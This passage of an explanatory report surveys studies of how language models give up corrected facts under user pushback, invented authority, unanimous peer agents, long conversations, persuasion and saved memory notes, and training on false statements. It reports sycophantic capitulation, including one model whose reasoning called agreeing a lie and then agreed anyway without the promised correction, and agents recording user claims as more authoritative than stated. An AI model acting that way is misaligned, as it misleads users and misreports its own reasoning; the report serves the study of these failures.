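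Both studies used models from 2019 and 2023, and the results depend on the method of correction as well as the model. In Slocum and colleagues' debate test, a newer model kept most of the facts it had learned from synthetic documents through four turns of argument. Models also differ in how they respond to doubt about facts they learned during ordinary training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used questions that each model answered correctly even after the researchers swapped the answer options. An objection with no content overturned 0.8 percent of these answers in Gemma 2 9B, 10.7 percent in Mistral 7B and 38.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

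### Asserting the old answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with its user ahead of accuracy. Researchers have traced it partly to post-training, which rewards agreement because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreeable ones.

Naming a wrong answer usually moves a model towards it far more than doubt alone does. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three small models with a standard objection, "I think you are wrong are you sure?". Adding a sentence that named an answer raised the share of replies matching that answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because a model that gives up its answer without hearing an alternative could settle on any of the others. In three of five comparisons, an objection that named an answer had more effect after the model had replied than before,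 so a developer should try both timings.

A model that keeps its answer when a user states the opposite opinion may still change it when the user only disputes it, and vice versa. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral dilemmas. The user either stated the opposite opinion or mildly disputed the model's answer without offering another. An opposing opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than the control did, while a mild dispute added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an opposing opinion added 13.1 points and a mild dispute added 21.7. Across ten of the models, the rankings on the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated.

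The effects of both objections were 35 to 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's answers had varied between attempts. These were moral judgments, but if the same holds for factual beliefs, a correction that works only most of the time will be especially easy to undo with objections.

Current models still often give in on factual questions. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models 100 questions that each assumed something false, for example that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. Another language model played a user who kept insisting on the false assumption and adapted each message to the last reply. The researchers counted a collapse only when the tested model stated the falsehood as a general truth in its own voice.

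| Model | Collapsed within five turns | Never stated the right answer at first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% |

The first column includes the cases in the second. The rates kept rising in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have affected its own score.

Models usually retained the fact even when they gave in. Tang and colleagues could read some models' written reasoning, and it still contained the right position in 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analysed in which the model gave in. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

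A system prompt that stresses factual accuracy can reduce sycophancy considerably. *FIGS* (2026) tested models in conversations of several turns, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a factual one. The share of sycophantic failures fell from 64 to 7 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 49 to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra failed 3.1 percent of the time with the factual prompt. The drawback was that Gemini, with the factual prompt, failed 46 of 110 separate tests of whether it could offer validation when appropriate.

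The models in these sycophancy tests had learned the right answers in ordinary training. Knowledge added by direct edits tends to be weaker, so a corrected fact could be less robust than these figures suggest.

### Claiming authority

A user can support the old answer with a claim of expertise, a made-up reason or a fake citation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how much the apparent source of a claim matters. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, along with a claim that a wrong option was right. To make the claim more convincing, they chose the wrong option another model had found most plausible.

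The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often than either when it came from an expert, a reference work or several independent sources. They also followed it more often when the source was described as having a better record of accuracy. When a user and a more credible source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's.

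These results suggest that sycophancy is only part of the explanation. In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models seem to treat anything in the context as evidence and to give unsupported assertions too much weight.

That means someone could mislead a model by inventing a source. A false answer from a lookup tool was among the most persuasive claims, and for most models a user's report of such an answer was nearly as persuasive. In the bushfire example, "I just checked the police website and it says 183" is probably a harder test than "I think it was 183".

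### Adding a unanimous group

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work on a task together and read each other's answers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested what happens when the other agents agree. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets covering logic puzzles, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Each model then read six simulated peers' answers, which gave no reasons (for example, "I think this answer is (B)"), and answered again.

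In the mixed condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three chose different wrong ones. In the other two conditions, all six agreed on the right answer or on the same wrong one. A harmful change turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a helpful change turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| Model | Harmful changes, mixed peers | Harmful changes, all wrong | Helpful changes, mixed peers | Helpful changes, all right |
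|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Harmful changes rose by 47.3 percentage points when a model's peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, while helpful changes rose by only 18.8 points when they unanimously gave the right one. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but they caution that the two figures come from different questions. A model can make a harmful change only on questions it first got right, and a helpful one only on questions it first got wrong, which are probably harder.

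Another weakness of the comparison is that the right answer already had three of the six votes in the mixed condition, so making all the peers right was a smaller change than making them all wrong. Qwen, for instance, followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. The models also varied very widely around the averages, and Gemma gave up only 18.4 percent of its right answers to a unanimous wrong group.

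Authority labels had less effect than agreement among the peers. Calling one peer a "team leader" or similar raised harmful changes from 15.6 to 20.6 percent when the peers were split, and from 62.9 to 65.0 percent when they were all wrong. Another test raised the number of labelled peers from one to five while the unlabelled ones backed a different answer. The models switched to the labelled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often if it was right and 28 points more often if it was wrong. But each added label also added a vote for that answer, so the test can't separate the effect of authority from the effect of more peers backing the answer.

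*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) increased the pressure more gradually, on 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. It used questions from MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and SimpleQA, which asks for a fact without giving answer options. The table shows how often the models switched from a right answer to the group's wrong one.

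| What the other models did | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 42.5% |
| Most gave the wrong answer, one gave the right one | 15.3% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 71.0% |
| All four also said they were certain | 18.6% | 58.3% |
| All four also gave a brief reason | 24.9% | 74.2% |

The SimpleQA results are the closer guide to how a corrected fact would fare, because a model has to recall such a fact and can't work it out. The models gave up answers that were numbers, like the bushfire figure, 77.5 percent of the time. But they had answered only about 9 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly at first, so the SimpleQA rates describe a small and unusual set of answers. On MMLU, some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. The models were more likely to know the answers they had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, yet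 a unanimous group still overturned 14.7 percent of those.

People also conform to groups. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants often abandoned a correct judgment when everyone else in the room contradicted it. A single dissenter made this less common, as it did for the models. Votes without reasons accounted for nearly all of the effect on the models, and adding a reason increased it by only two or three points. In Nyhan, Porter and Wood's climate experiment, by contrast, arguments had an effect but coverage of the dispute did not. The situations are quite different, though, because nobody in that experiment directly told participants that they were wrong.

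### When giving way is right

A model that never yields would pass every test so far, but users could not correct it either. Its stored figure may be out of date, or the developer's correction may itself contain a mistake. Tests of firmness therefore need a counterpart in which the other side is right. Hussain and Nielbo measure both:

$$\text{resistance}=\frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong peers}}{\text{answers right at first}}$$

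$$\text{receptivity}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected by right peers}}{\text{answers wrong at first}}$$

They tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity, including one they wrote to improve both resistance and receptivity. Every prompt that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. The strongest earlier method, which asks the model to reflect, raised resistance by 7.9 points on MMLU but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. A model that sees only its own answer and the group's cannot tell whether the majority is right, so a prompt can only make it more or less likely to agree with the group.

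Letting the models reason step by step raised both scores, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects such as maths and physics where they could work out the answer themselves. It made no clear difference to either score in subjects that depend on recall, so reasoning alone is unlikely to protect the bushfire figure. Looking up the police statement might protect it. Hussain and Nielbo expect such checks to help but did not test any.

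The same trade-off appears between current models. Shapira and colleagues ran a version of their test in which half the claims were correct and would have improved the model's answer. Claude Opus 5 was less likely than Claude Sonnet 5 to adopt answers from users, but also less likely to adopt them from credible sources. Opus adopted 21 percent of users' answers and 27 percent of those from credible sources, while Sonnet adopted 78 percent and 98 percent. System prompts that warned the models only about users also made them less willing to accept answers from reliable sources.

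Training can sometimes make a model better both at resisting unsupported pushback and at correcting its errors when shown evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep right answers when a user pushed back without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B then yielded 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its own errors about 50 points less often when shown evidence. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased justified corrections by about 10. Training on both skills together gave better results in several cases but did not remove the conflict between them everywhere.

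A single rate of changed answers would not show whether a model had reworked the problem, or whether it had given up a right answer or a wrong one. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, objections led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing new working, and when the user stated an opposing view, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

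To test the bushfire correction, a developer could pair each hostile prompt with a legitimate one. The model should keep to 24 if a user only insists on 183, but if a user pastes a later police statement that revises the figure to 26, it should use 26 and cite the statement. A forged statement would look the same in the prompt, so a model that can search should check the police website before it accepts a new figure.

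## When the conversation or reading grows long

The contradictions described so far took one message or a few turns. A conversation with a chatbot can run to hundreds of messages, and an AI agent may read several books' worth of text during one task. If a user gives the police figure of 24 only at the start of a long conversation, the figure may lose its effect as more text follows. A long argument or document might also change the model's answer even when the figure is in its weights. Researchers have to test these two possibilities separately.

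Both tests need neutral text of equal length as a control, just as Nyhan, Porter and Wood's climate experiment used unrelated articles. Suppose a model answers 24 in 90 percent of tests right after the correction, but in only 60 percent after reading fifty pages that blame arsonists. If fifty pages about gardening lower the rate to 85 percent, length accounts for 5 of the 30 lost points and the contrary content for the other 25.

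| What the model reads before the question | What the result provides |
|---|---|
| The correction only | The initial effect |
| The correction, then text about gardening | The loss from length or distance |
| The correction, then equally long text blaming arsonists | The further loss from contrary content |
| The text about gardening, without the correction | The uncorrected baseline |

When a correction was made by changing the model's weights, the developer gives the same texts to the corrected model and an uncorrected copy, without stating the correction in either one's context.

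### Length on its own

Neutral text seems to do little harm in most cases. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports near-perfect recall of key facts over a very long, noisy conversation, a result that surprised the researchers. In *ProactBench* (2026), for 15 of 16 models, the number of turns since a user had mentioned a detail did not reliably predict whether the model would use it.

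*BioMem* (2026) controlled for length more carefully. It moved irrelevant sessions within a conversation so that the relevant evidence came earlier or later while the total length stayed the same. One memory system scored above 81 percent when the evidence was up to 26,000 tokens back, and 76.7 percent at the greatest distances, which reached 42,000 tokens. Another system's scores showed no consistent trend with distance.

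Systems may make less use of evidence from the middle of a long history. Most systems in *Mem2ActBench* (2026) made the least use of evidence that appeared between a quarter and halfway through. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found a similar dip in histories of about 400,000 tokens or more. However, evidence that first appeared early often had more chances to recur, which may have raised scores for early evidence.

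All these tests concern details that nobody disputed. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) planted a wrong number in arithmetic problems, let a small Llama model build on it, and then told the model which part to recheck. Adding unrelated text between the error and the correction did not reduce recovery. The model recovered the right answer 62 percent of the time with no such text and 79 percent with the most. But when the conversation kept reusing the wrong number, recovery fell from 79 percent after one turn to 50 percent after eight. Each figure comes from only 24 trials. The unrelated text also came before the correction, so the test does not show how long a correction lasts once the model has read it.

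### Old values that stay in the context

When a falsehood and its correction are both in the context, the falsehood can still influence the model's predictions. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave nine models pairs of statements, such as one placing a meeting on Thursday and a correction moving it to Monday. In the control, the first statement placed a dinner on Thursday instead, so the word "Thursday" appeared just as often. In eight of the nine models, the overridden statement raised the log-odds of the old value against the right one by 0.6 to 2.3 over the control, which multiplies the odds by about 2 to 10. The right value could still be the likelier answer, so these figures don't measure how often the models answered wrongly.

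Models are more likely to answer with an old value when the context contains many of them. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) changed a variable's value repeatedly and padded the prompts with unrelated lines to keep them the same length. Qwen2.5-7B made almost no mistakes when the value never changed, but its accuracy fell as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o also made mistakes with 64 old values, although it correctly answered every prompt of the same length in which the value never changed.

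A simplified network with one attention layer shows how this can happen. Each value in the text gets an attention score *s*, and the network copies a value with a probability that depends on its score. With one current value, *c*, and *k* old ones,

$$P(\text{current})=\frac{e^{s_c/T}}{e^{s_c/T}+\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *T* sets how sharply the network favours high scores. Suppose the current value gets four times the weight of any single old one. Against one old value, the network copies it 4/5 of the time, or 80 percent. Against eight, it does so only 4/12 of the time, or 33 percent, even though it has read the current value just as clearly. In larger models, Guo and colleagues could usually still recover the current value from the model's internal activity when the answer was wrong.

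Mentioning the old value again can also lead a model to return to it, even if the sentence calls the value outdated. When Guo and colleagues moved such a sentence closer to the question, without changing any of the messages, the share of Qwen's answers that gave an old value rose from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4o gave no old values in either case. The researchers also repaired the way a much smaller model processed an update. The repair fixed 92.8 percent of the failures when the question came right after the update, but only 8.7 percent when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came between them.

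Newer models handle simple lists of changes well. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 prompts containing 256 old values correctly, while GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of them. But newer models still struggle to work out the current state from a complicated history. On logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-build operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's failures came from reaching its output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the current state. Remembering one correction is much easier than tracking these logs.

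People and models also seem to differ in whether old or new information interferes more with recall. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, showed 39 models lists that gave each of 46 categories up to 300 successive values. When they asked for the latest value, average accuracy fell from 94 percent with three values per category to 3 percent with 300. When they asked for the first value, it fell from 94 to 25 percent. Longer lists also meant more text, but both questions used the same lists, so length cannot explain the gap between them. In similar memory experiments, people usually have more trouble recalling the earlier material, because new material displaces it.

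Correcting one claim once is more like the short lists, which most models handled well. Claude Opus 4.5 also did nearly as well on the latest values as on the first ones. Still, the results suggest that a correction may work less well when it comes after many earlier versions of a claim.

### When the user withdraws a false claim

A user who has insisted on 183 may later admit the mistake. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether models then return to their original answers. In conversations with seven small models, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew it or asked the model to ignore it. The remaining effect is

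$$\Delta=p_{\text{after}}(w)-p_{\text{clean}}(w)$$

where *w* is the wrong answer and "clean" means a conversation without the false claim. After a request to ignore the earlier pressure, the wrong answer was still more likely than in the clean conversation, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. Neutral dialogue produced a difference of −0.7 points, so length was not the cause.

An explicit retraction restored the original behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, while deleting the exchange restored it in all 14. Adding reliable evidence raised accuracy from 36.8 to 92.9 percent, even with the false claims still in place. But Shnaidman took this evidence from the test's own answers, and a real system would have to find such evidence itself.

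Some of the lasting effect may come from the model's own earlier replies. The conversations contained the answers the model gave under pressure, and Shnaidman did not separate their influence from the user's. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how a model's early misreading of a task can keep affecting its replies after the user has clarified the task. It cites experiments in which removing the model's messages recovered much of the lost accuracy.

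None of these experiments covers the simplest version of the bushfire case, in which a model has the wrong figure in its weights, reads one true correction, and then answers after increasing amounts of neutral text. The tests of plain recall suggest that the model would usually still give the corrected figure, but in those tests the models' stored beliefs did not contradict what they had to recall.

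### Debates, persuasion and long reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether long conversations and documents shift a model's existing positions. A model first answered a question, or chose an action that implied an answer. It then took part in a conversation or gathered information. Finally, it faced the same question or choice again, with the accumulated text still in its context.

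In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of an issue. In the persuasion condition, one model used a set technique to try to change the other's mind. Each conversation lasted ten rounds, and both conditions used 30 requests that raised safety concerns and 30 moral dilemmas.

Four models took part in these conversations. The same four, plus Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, read political works of up to 80,000 words and researched political and historical figures on the web, without anyone trying to persuade them. Geng and colleagues measured the effect with 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The table shows how often the models' stated positions changed, then how often their actions did. The persuasion results are for arguments that relied on information.

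| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7%; 40.6% | 72.7%; 43.3% | 13.5%; 10.1% | 1.7%; 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9%; 40.0% | 27.2%; 37.8% | 18.4%; 17.8% | 10.6%; 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4%; 23.9% | 37.8%; 25.0% | 12.2%; 9.1% | 10.1%; 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4%; 17.8% | 24.4%; 19.4% | 6.7%; 15.6% | 5.3%; 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0%; 25.6% | 9.5%; 23.6% |
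| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2%; 23.3% | 10.8%; 24.7% |

GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases after a debate, and Grok 4 did so in 27.2 percent after reading. Debate and persuasion had larger effects than reading or research in every model that did all four, but the questions differed too, so the activity may not explain the whole gap. The research agents also mostly kept short excerpts and summaries, which gave them less material than a whole book would have.

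Stated positions and actions often changed by different amounts. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its action after 40 percent of debates but its stated position after 25 percent. Stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A test that only asks the model for its opinion could therefore miss part of the effect.

The main results compare answers before and after each activity, but not with answers after neutral text of equal length. Some of the changes could therefore be ordinary variation between attempts. But length alone cannot explain why reading moved the models' stated positions in the political direction of the text.

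A follow-up test also suggests that the content of the reading matters. The test used three conservative works and ten survey questions. Grok 4 changed its position in 90 percent of cases after reading the full text, 76.7 percent after reading only the 10 sentences most relevant to each question, and 90 percent after reading the 50 most relevant. Hiding the relevant sentences in the full text had little effect on Grok's shift. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information, though either seems to have been enough to shift Grok. DeepSeek's shifts were much smaller and less regular.

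One of the five persuasion techniques, "elite cues", told the model that high-status people hold a view. It changed GPT-5's stated position in 64.4 percent of cases, less often than information or appeals to empathy, and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 15.1 percent, the lowest rate of the five. On DeepSeek it was slightly more effective than the other techniques. Elite cues were therefore not consistently more effective than the other techniques, although cues from politicians seem to matter a great deal to the public.

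These were moral, safety and political positions, not factual errors. Changing a position on a dilemma after a good argument may be reasonable, but changing 24 to 183 is a mistake. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the table. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately, with the persuasive text still present, so they did not test whether the shifts would last through later conversation.

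Long conversations can also affect how a model represents facts internally. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked the internal signal that separates factual from false statements. The signal shifted during a conversation about chakras and returned only partly after the model criticised its own earlier replies.

### Whether drift keeps growing

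*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that models drifted from their starting point during a conversation, but that the drift levelled off. If it kept growing with each turn, any correction would eventually fail in a long enough conversation. In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a more casual style. In another, they played customers with fixed goals in simulated shops and airlines.

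At each turn, Dongre and colleagues compared the model's word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for behaviour that kept to the original goal. They call the difference *D* and describe its change from one turn to the next with a straight line plus noise:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\text{noise}$$

The equilibrium *D*\* is the level at which the expected change is zero, so *D*\* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.202 and *b* was −1.432:

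$$D^*=\frac{29.202}{1.432}\approx 20.4$$

If the model starts at 10, the formula without noise gives 24.9, 18.5 and 21.2 for the next three turns. Each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + *b*, or −0.432, so the value overshoots by less each time.

The fitted line is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. If *D* varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and *b* would be close to −1. Without reminders, *b* was −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns, so there were very few changes to fit. Reminders of the goal lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B but slightly raised it for the 70B version.

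The experiment therefore suggests only that drift did not keep growing over a short conversation. It measured style and goals, not facts. Drift could also stop growing while the model still gives a bad answer, for example if it settles on 183 and keeps repeating it.

### Telling justified revision from drift

A long conversation, like a single objection, may contain good reasons to change an answer. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tried to separate justified revision from drift. It used 2,400 histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions, of simulated users whose opinions sometimes changed. Some sessions introduced new evidence, and others only applied conversational pressure. After each session, the models estimated what the user believed.

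Their Evidence Sensitivity Index compares the two kinds of session:

$$\text{ESI}=u_{\text{evidence}}-u_{\text{pressure}}$$

Each *u* is the share of sessions in which the model's estimate changes by more than a set amount. A model that changes its estimate in 80 percent of evidence sessions and 20 percent of pressure sessions scores 0.6. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama 3 8B 0.19. GPT-4o was better at tracking real changes of opinion, while Claude scored higher on a separate measure of resistance to drift.

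That second measure is doubtful. Its formula depends on how far the model's estimate moves in the same direction as the user's true opinion, but it applies to sessions in which the true opinion should not move. If the opinion stays the same, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does. The conversations were also written in advance, so the tested models could not influence the users, although Myakala and colleagues interpret the results partly in terms of such influence.

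*BeliefShift* measures how well a model tracks someone else's beliefs, and the models it tested are now old. But a developer could apply the evidence index to a model's own answers by pairing genuine police updates with equally long passages in which someone insists on 183 without giving evidence.

### Corrections in saved notes

A correction in one conversation normally has no effect on the next. *Not One Belief* (2026) used 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice. Supplying the right answer in the conversation fixed 75 to 95 percent of these errors, depending on the wording, but none stayed fixed when the original question was asked in a fresh chat. Many assistants now save notes between sessions, and these notes can carry either the correction or the falsehood into later conversations.

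*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two agent systems. A simulated user made a claim in one chat, and the agent decided whether to save it. In a new chat, the agent then answered questions for which the claim might matter. Its answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of cases when it had saved a note and 35.6 percent when it had not. GPT-6 Sol relied on the claim much less often than most models, in 13 to 15 percent of cases overall. Because the agents chose what to save, the cases with and without notes may have differed in other ways. The claims were mostly preferences and social judgments.

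Saving a claim can also make it look more certain. In 38.8 percent of runs, the agent's note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had. For example, "I read that it was 183" could become "183 arsonists" in the agent's memory. In tests with one model, editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but the gain was small. Editing reduced reliance on the claim from 36.3 to 30.3 percent in one system and from 37.9 to 31.6 percent in the other.

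A model may be unable to use a correction if the note it works from omits the original figures. In another of Kwon's experiments, a model calculating the cost of seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2 accepted a false statement that the pens came to $27, so it reached a total of $55 instead of $46. A new session then began with only a short note and a message that the pens' subtotal was wrong. When the note kept the prices and quantities, two models recovered the right total in 99 to 100 percent of tests. When it kept only the wrong total, they never did, even after Kwon added neutral text to make it at least as long as the other note.

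The note with the wrong total was also worse than an empty one. Grok 4.3 always declined to answer when the note was empty, but gave a wrong total 57 percent of the time when the note contained one. An assistant's note about the fires should therefore record that, according to police, 183 people faced legal action and 24 of them faced charges over fires allegedly lit on purpose. A later reader could then see where the false figure came from.

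Assistants may also fail to apply an update they have stored. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens in which a later remark implied that an earlier one was out of date. For example, a user who had lived in Seattle might mention setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The best model answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. Models often found the new information but still accepted questions that assumed the old situation. An explicit correction should be easier to apply than these hints.

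A correction can later disappear from notes that an agent keeps rewriting. *KEEPER* (2026) describes one episode in which an agent's memory wrongly placed it in a bathroom, then correctly in a kitchen, and later gave the wrong location again. A developer should therefore check the saved note after several unrelated sessions, and ask the bushfire question both with the memory on and with it off.

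## Whether decisions change along with the corrected answer

A developer corrects the bushfire figure so that people who rely on the model make better decisions, such as how much to spend on preventing arson. Most of the tests described so far check whether the model states the corrected fact, and some check whether it can work out the consequences. But a model can answer a direct question correctly and still give other answers that lead to a wrong decision. Psychologists found a similar gap in people decades ago.

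### Reasoning from a retracted cause

Continued influence occurs when someone remembers or accepts a correction but still uses the falsehood in later reasoning. The best-known evidence comes from experiments about a warehouse fire, which the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in full in 1994. An early account, *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), describes an experiment in which 64 students read a series of short reports on the investigation. In one report, a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. In a later one, a police investigator stated that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty.

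The students then answered ten questions that called for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay. Those who had read the correction gave an average of 3.5 to 4.0 answers that fitted careless storage of paint and gas, compared with 1.3 in the control group. More than 90 percent of those who had read the correction recalled it. When the correction came made no clear difference, even if it was in the next report.

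One possible reason is that the correction left the fire unexplained. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) tested this with 81 students. Some of them also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, suggesting arson. The table gives average numbers per student.

| What the students read | Inferences based on paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
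|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, plus evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson, never any paint and gas | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The plain correction had almost no effect, although 95 percent of the students who read it remembered it. The alternative cause brought inferences close to the level seen in students who had never read about the paint and gas. But students who had read about the paint and gas still mentioned them about as often as before.

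Later studies support the effect, but their evidence for the remedy is less clear. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023, *I know It's false*) repeated the original comparison with 44 French speakers and again found that the retracted cause influenced their reasoning. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018, *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*) gave the same reports to 78 Americans online. This time the plain correction reduced references to the paint and gas. Adding evidence of arson had no clear further benefit, but the groups were too small to rule one out.

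How often people keep using a corrected falsehood also depends on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, between 50 and 81 percent of people who read about the warehouse acknowledged the correction but still used the falsehood at least once, compared with 18 to 25 percent of those who read about a van crash.

*You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) reviews this research and reports that more detailed corrections work better, but that even the best ones usually leave the falsehood with some influence. It suggests that people may never fit the correction into their understanding of the event, or that they may recall the falsehood but not the correction when they reason. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that warning people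 about the effect in advance also helps only partly.

### A game that turns answers into decisions

Tian and Rizoiu looked for a similar gap in language models. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then used the models' answers to play a game called Guess the Capital. The training data contained nothing about the game.

Each board shows eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. A simple program that has no geographic data must pick the capital. It sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four of the cities. It then picks the card whose expected answers are closest to the model's. Here is an invented board for France, with Y for yes and N for no.

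| City | Expected answers to questions 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Paris | Y N Y N Y N Y |
| Berlin | N Y Y N N Y Y |
| Rome | Y Y N N Y Y N |
| Madrid | N N N Y Y Y Y |
| Lisbon | Y N Y Y N Y N |
| Vienna | N Y Y Y Y N N |
| Athens | Y Y N Y N N Y |
| Oslo | N N N N N N N |

Question 1 is whether the capital of France is Paris, Rome, Lisbon or Athens. A model that answers every question correctly produces the pattern for Paris. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a model that gets one answer wrong still produces a pattern closest to the one for Paris.

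Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. If the model answers three of these as though Berlin were the capital and gets all the other questions right, the program picks Berlin. But suppose the model's answers match Berlin on questions 1 and 2 and Paris on questions 5 and 6, and it wrongly answers yes to question 4. The result, N Y Y Y Y N Y, differs from Paris on three questions, from Berlin on three and from Vienna on only one. The program therefore picks Vienna, which nobody taught the model to connect with France.

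To obtain each answer, Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities that the model gave to "true" and "false" for the four named cities, *S*, and for the other four, *S*′:

$$\ell(S)=\log P(\text{true}\mid S)-\log P(\text{false}\mid S)$$

The answer counts as yes if ℓ(*S*) is at least ℓ(*S*′). This comparison cancels any general tendency of the model to prefer "true" or "false".

After training on 1,000 false statements per capital, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. In the game, their answers led to it on only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of boards, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for matched models trained on true statements. Perhaps the effect was small because the training data for at least some of the models still included hundreds of true statements about each capital.

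A model could also answer the direct question correctly even though its decisions had changed. With 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, where a case is one country in one training run. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model's choice switched from the true capital to the false one. In these cases, its average preference for the true capital, measured as a difference in log-probability per token, had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15. A developer who records only which answer the model prefers would miss this drop.

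### What the correction did

Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether correcting the facts also corrected the decisions. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on text in which false statements replaced all the true ones about 11 capitals, and gave a "clean" copy the same training with true statements. They then trained both copies for 2,048 steps on text that included the true statements. They ran the experiment three times, with a different set of capitals each time.

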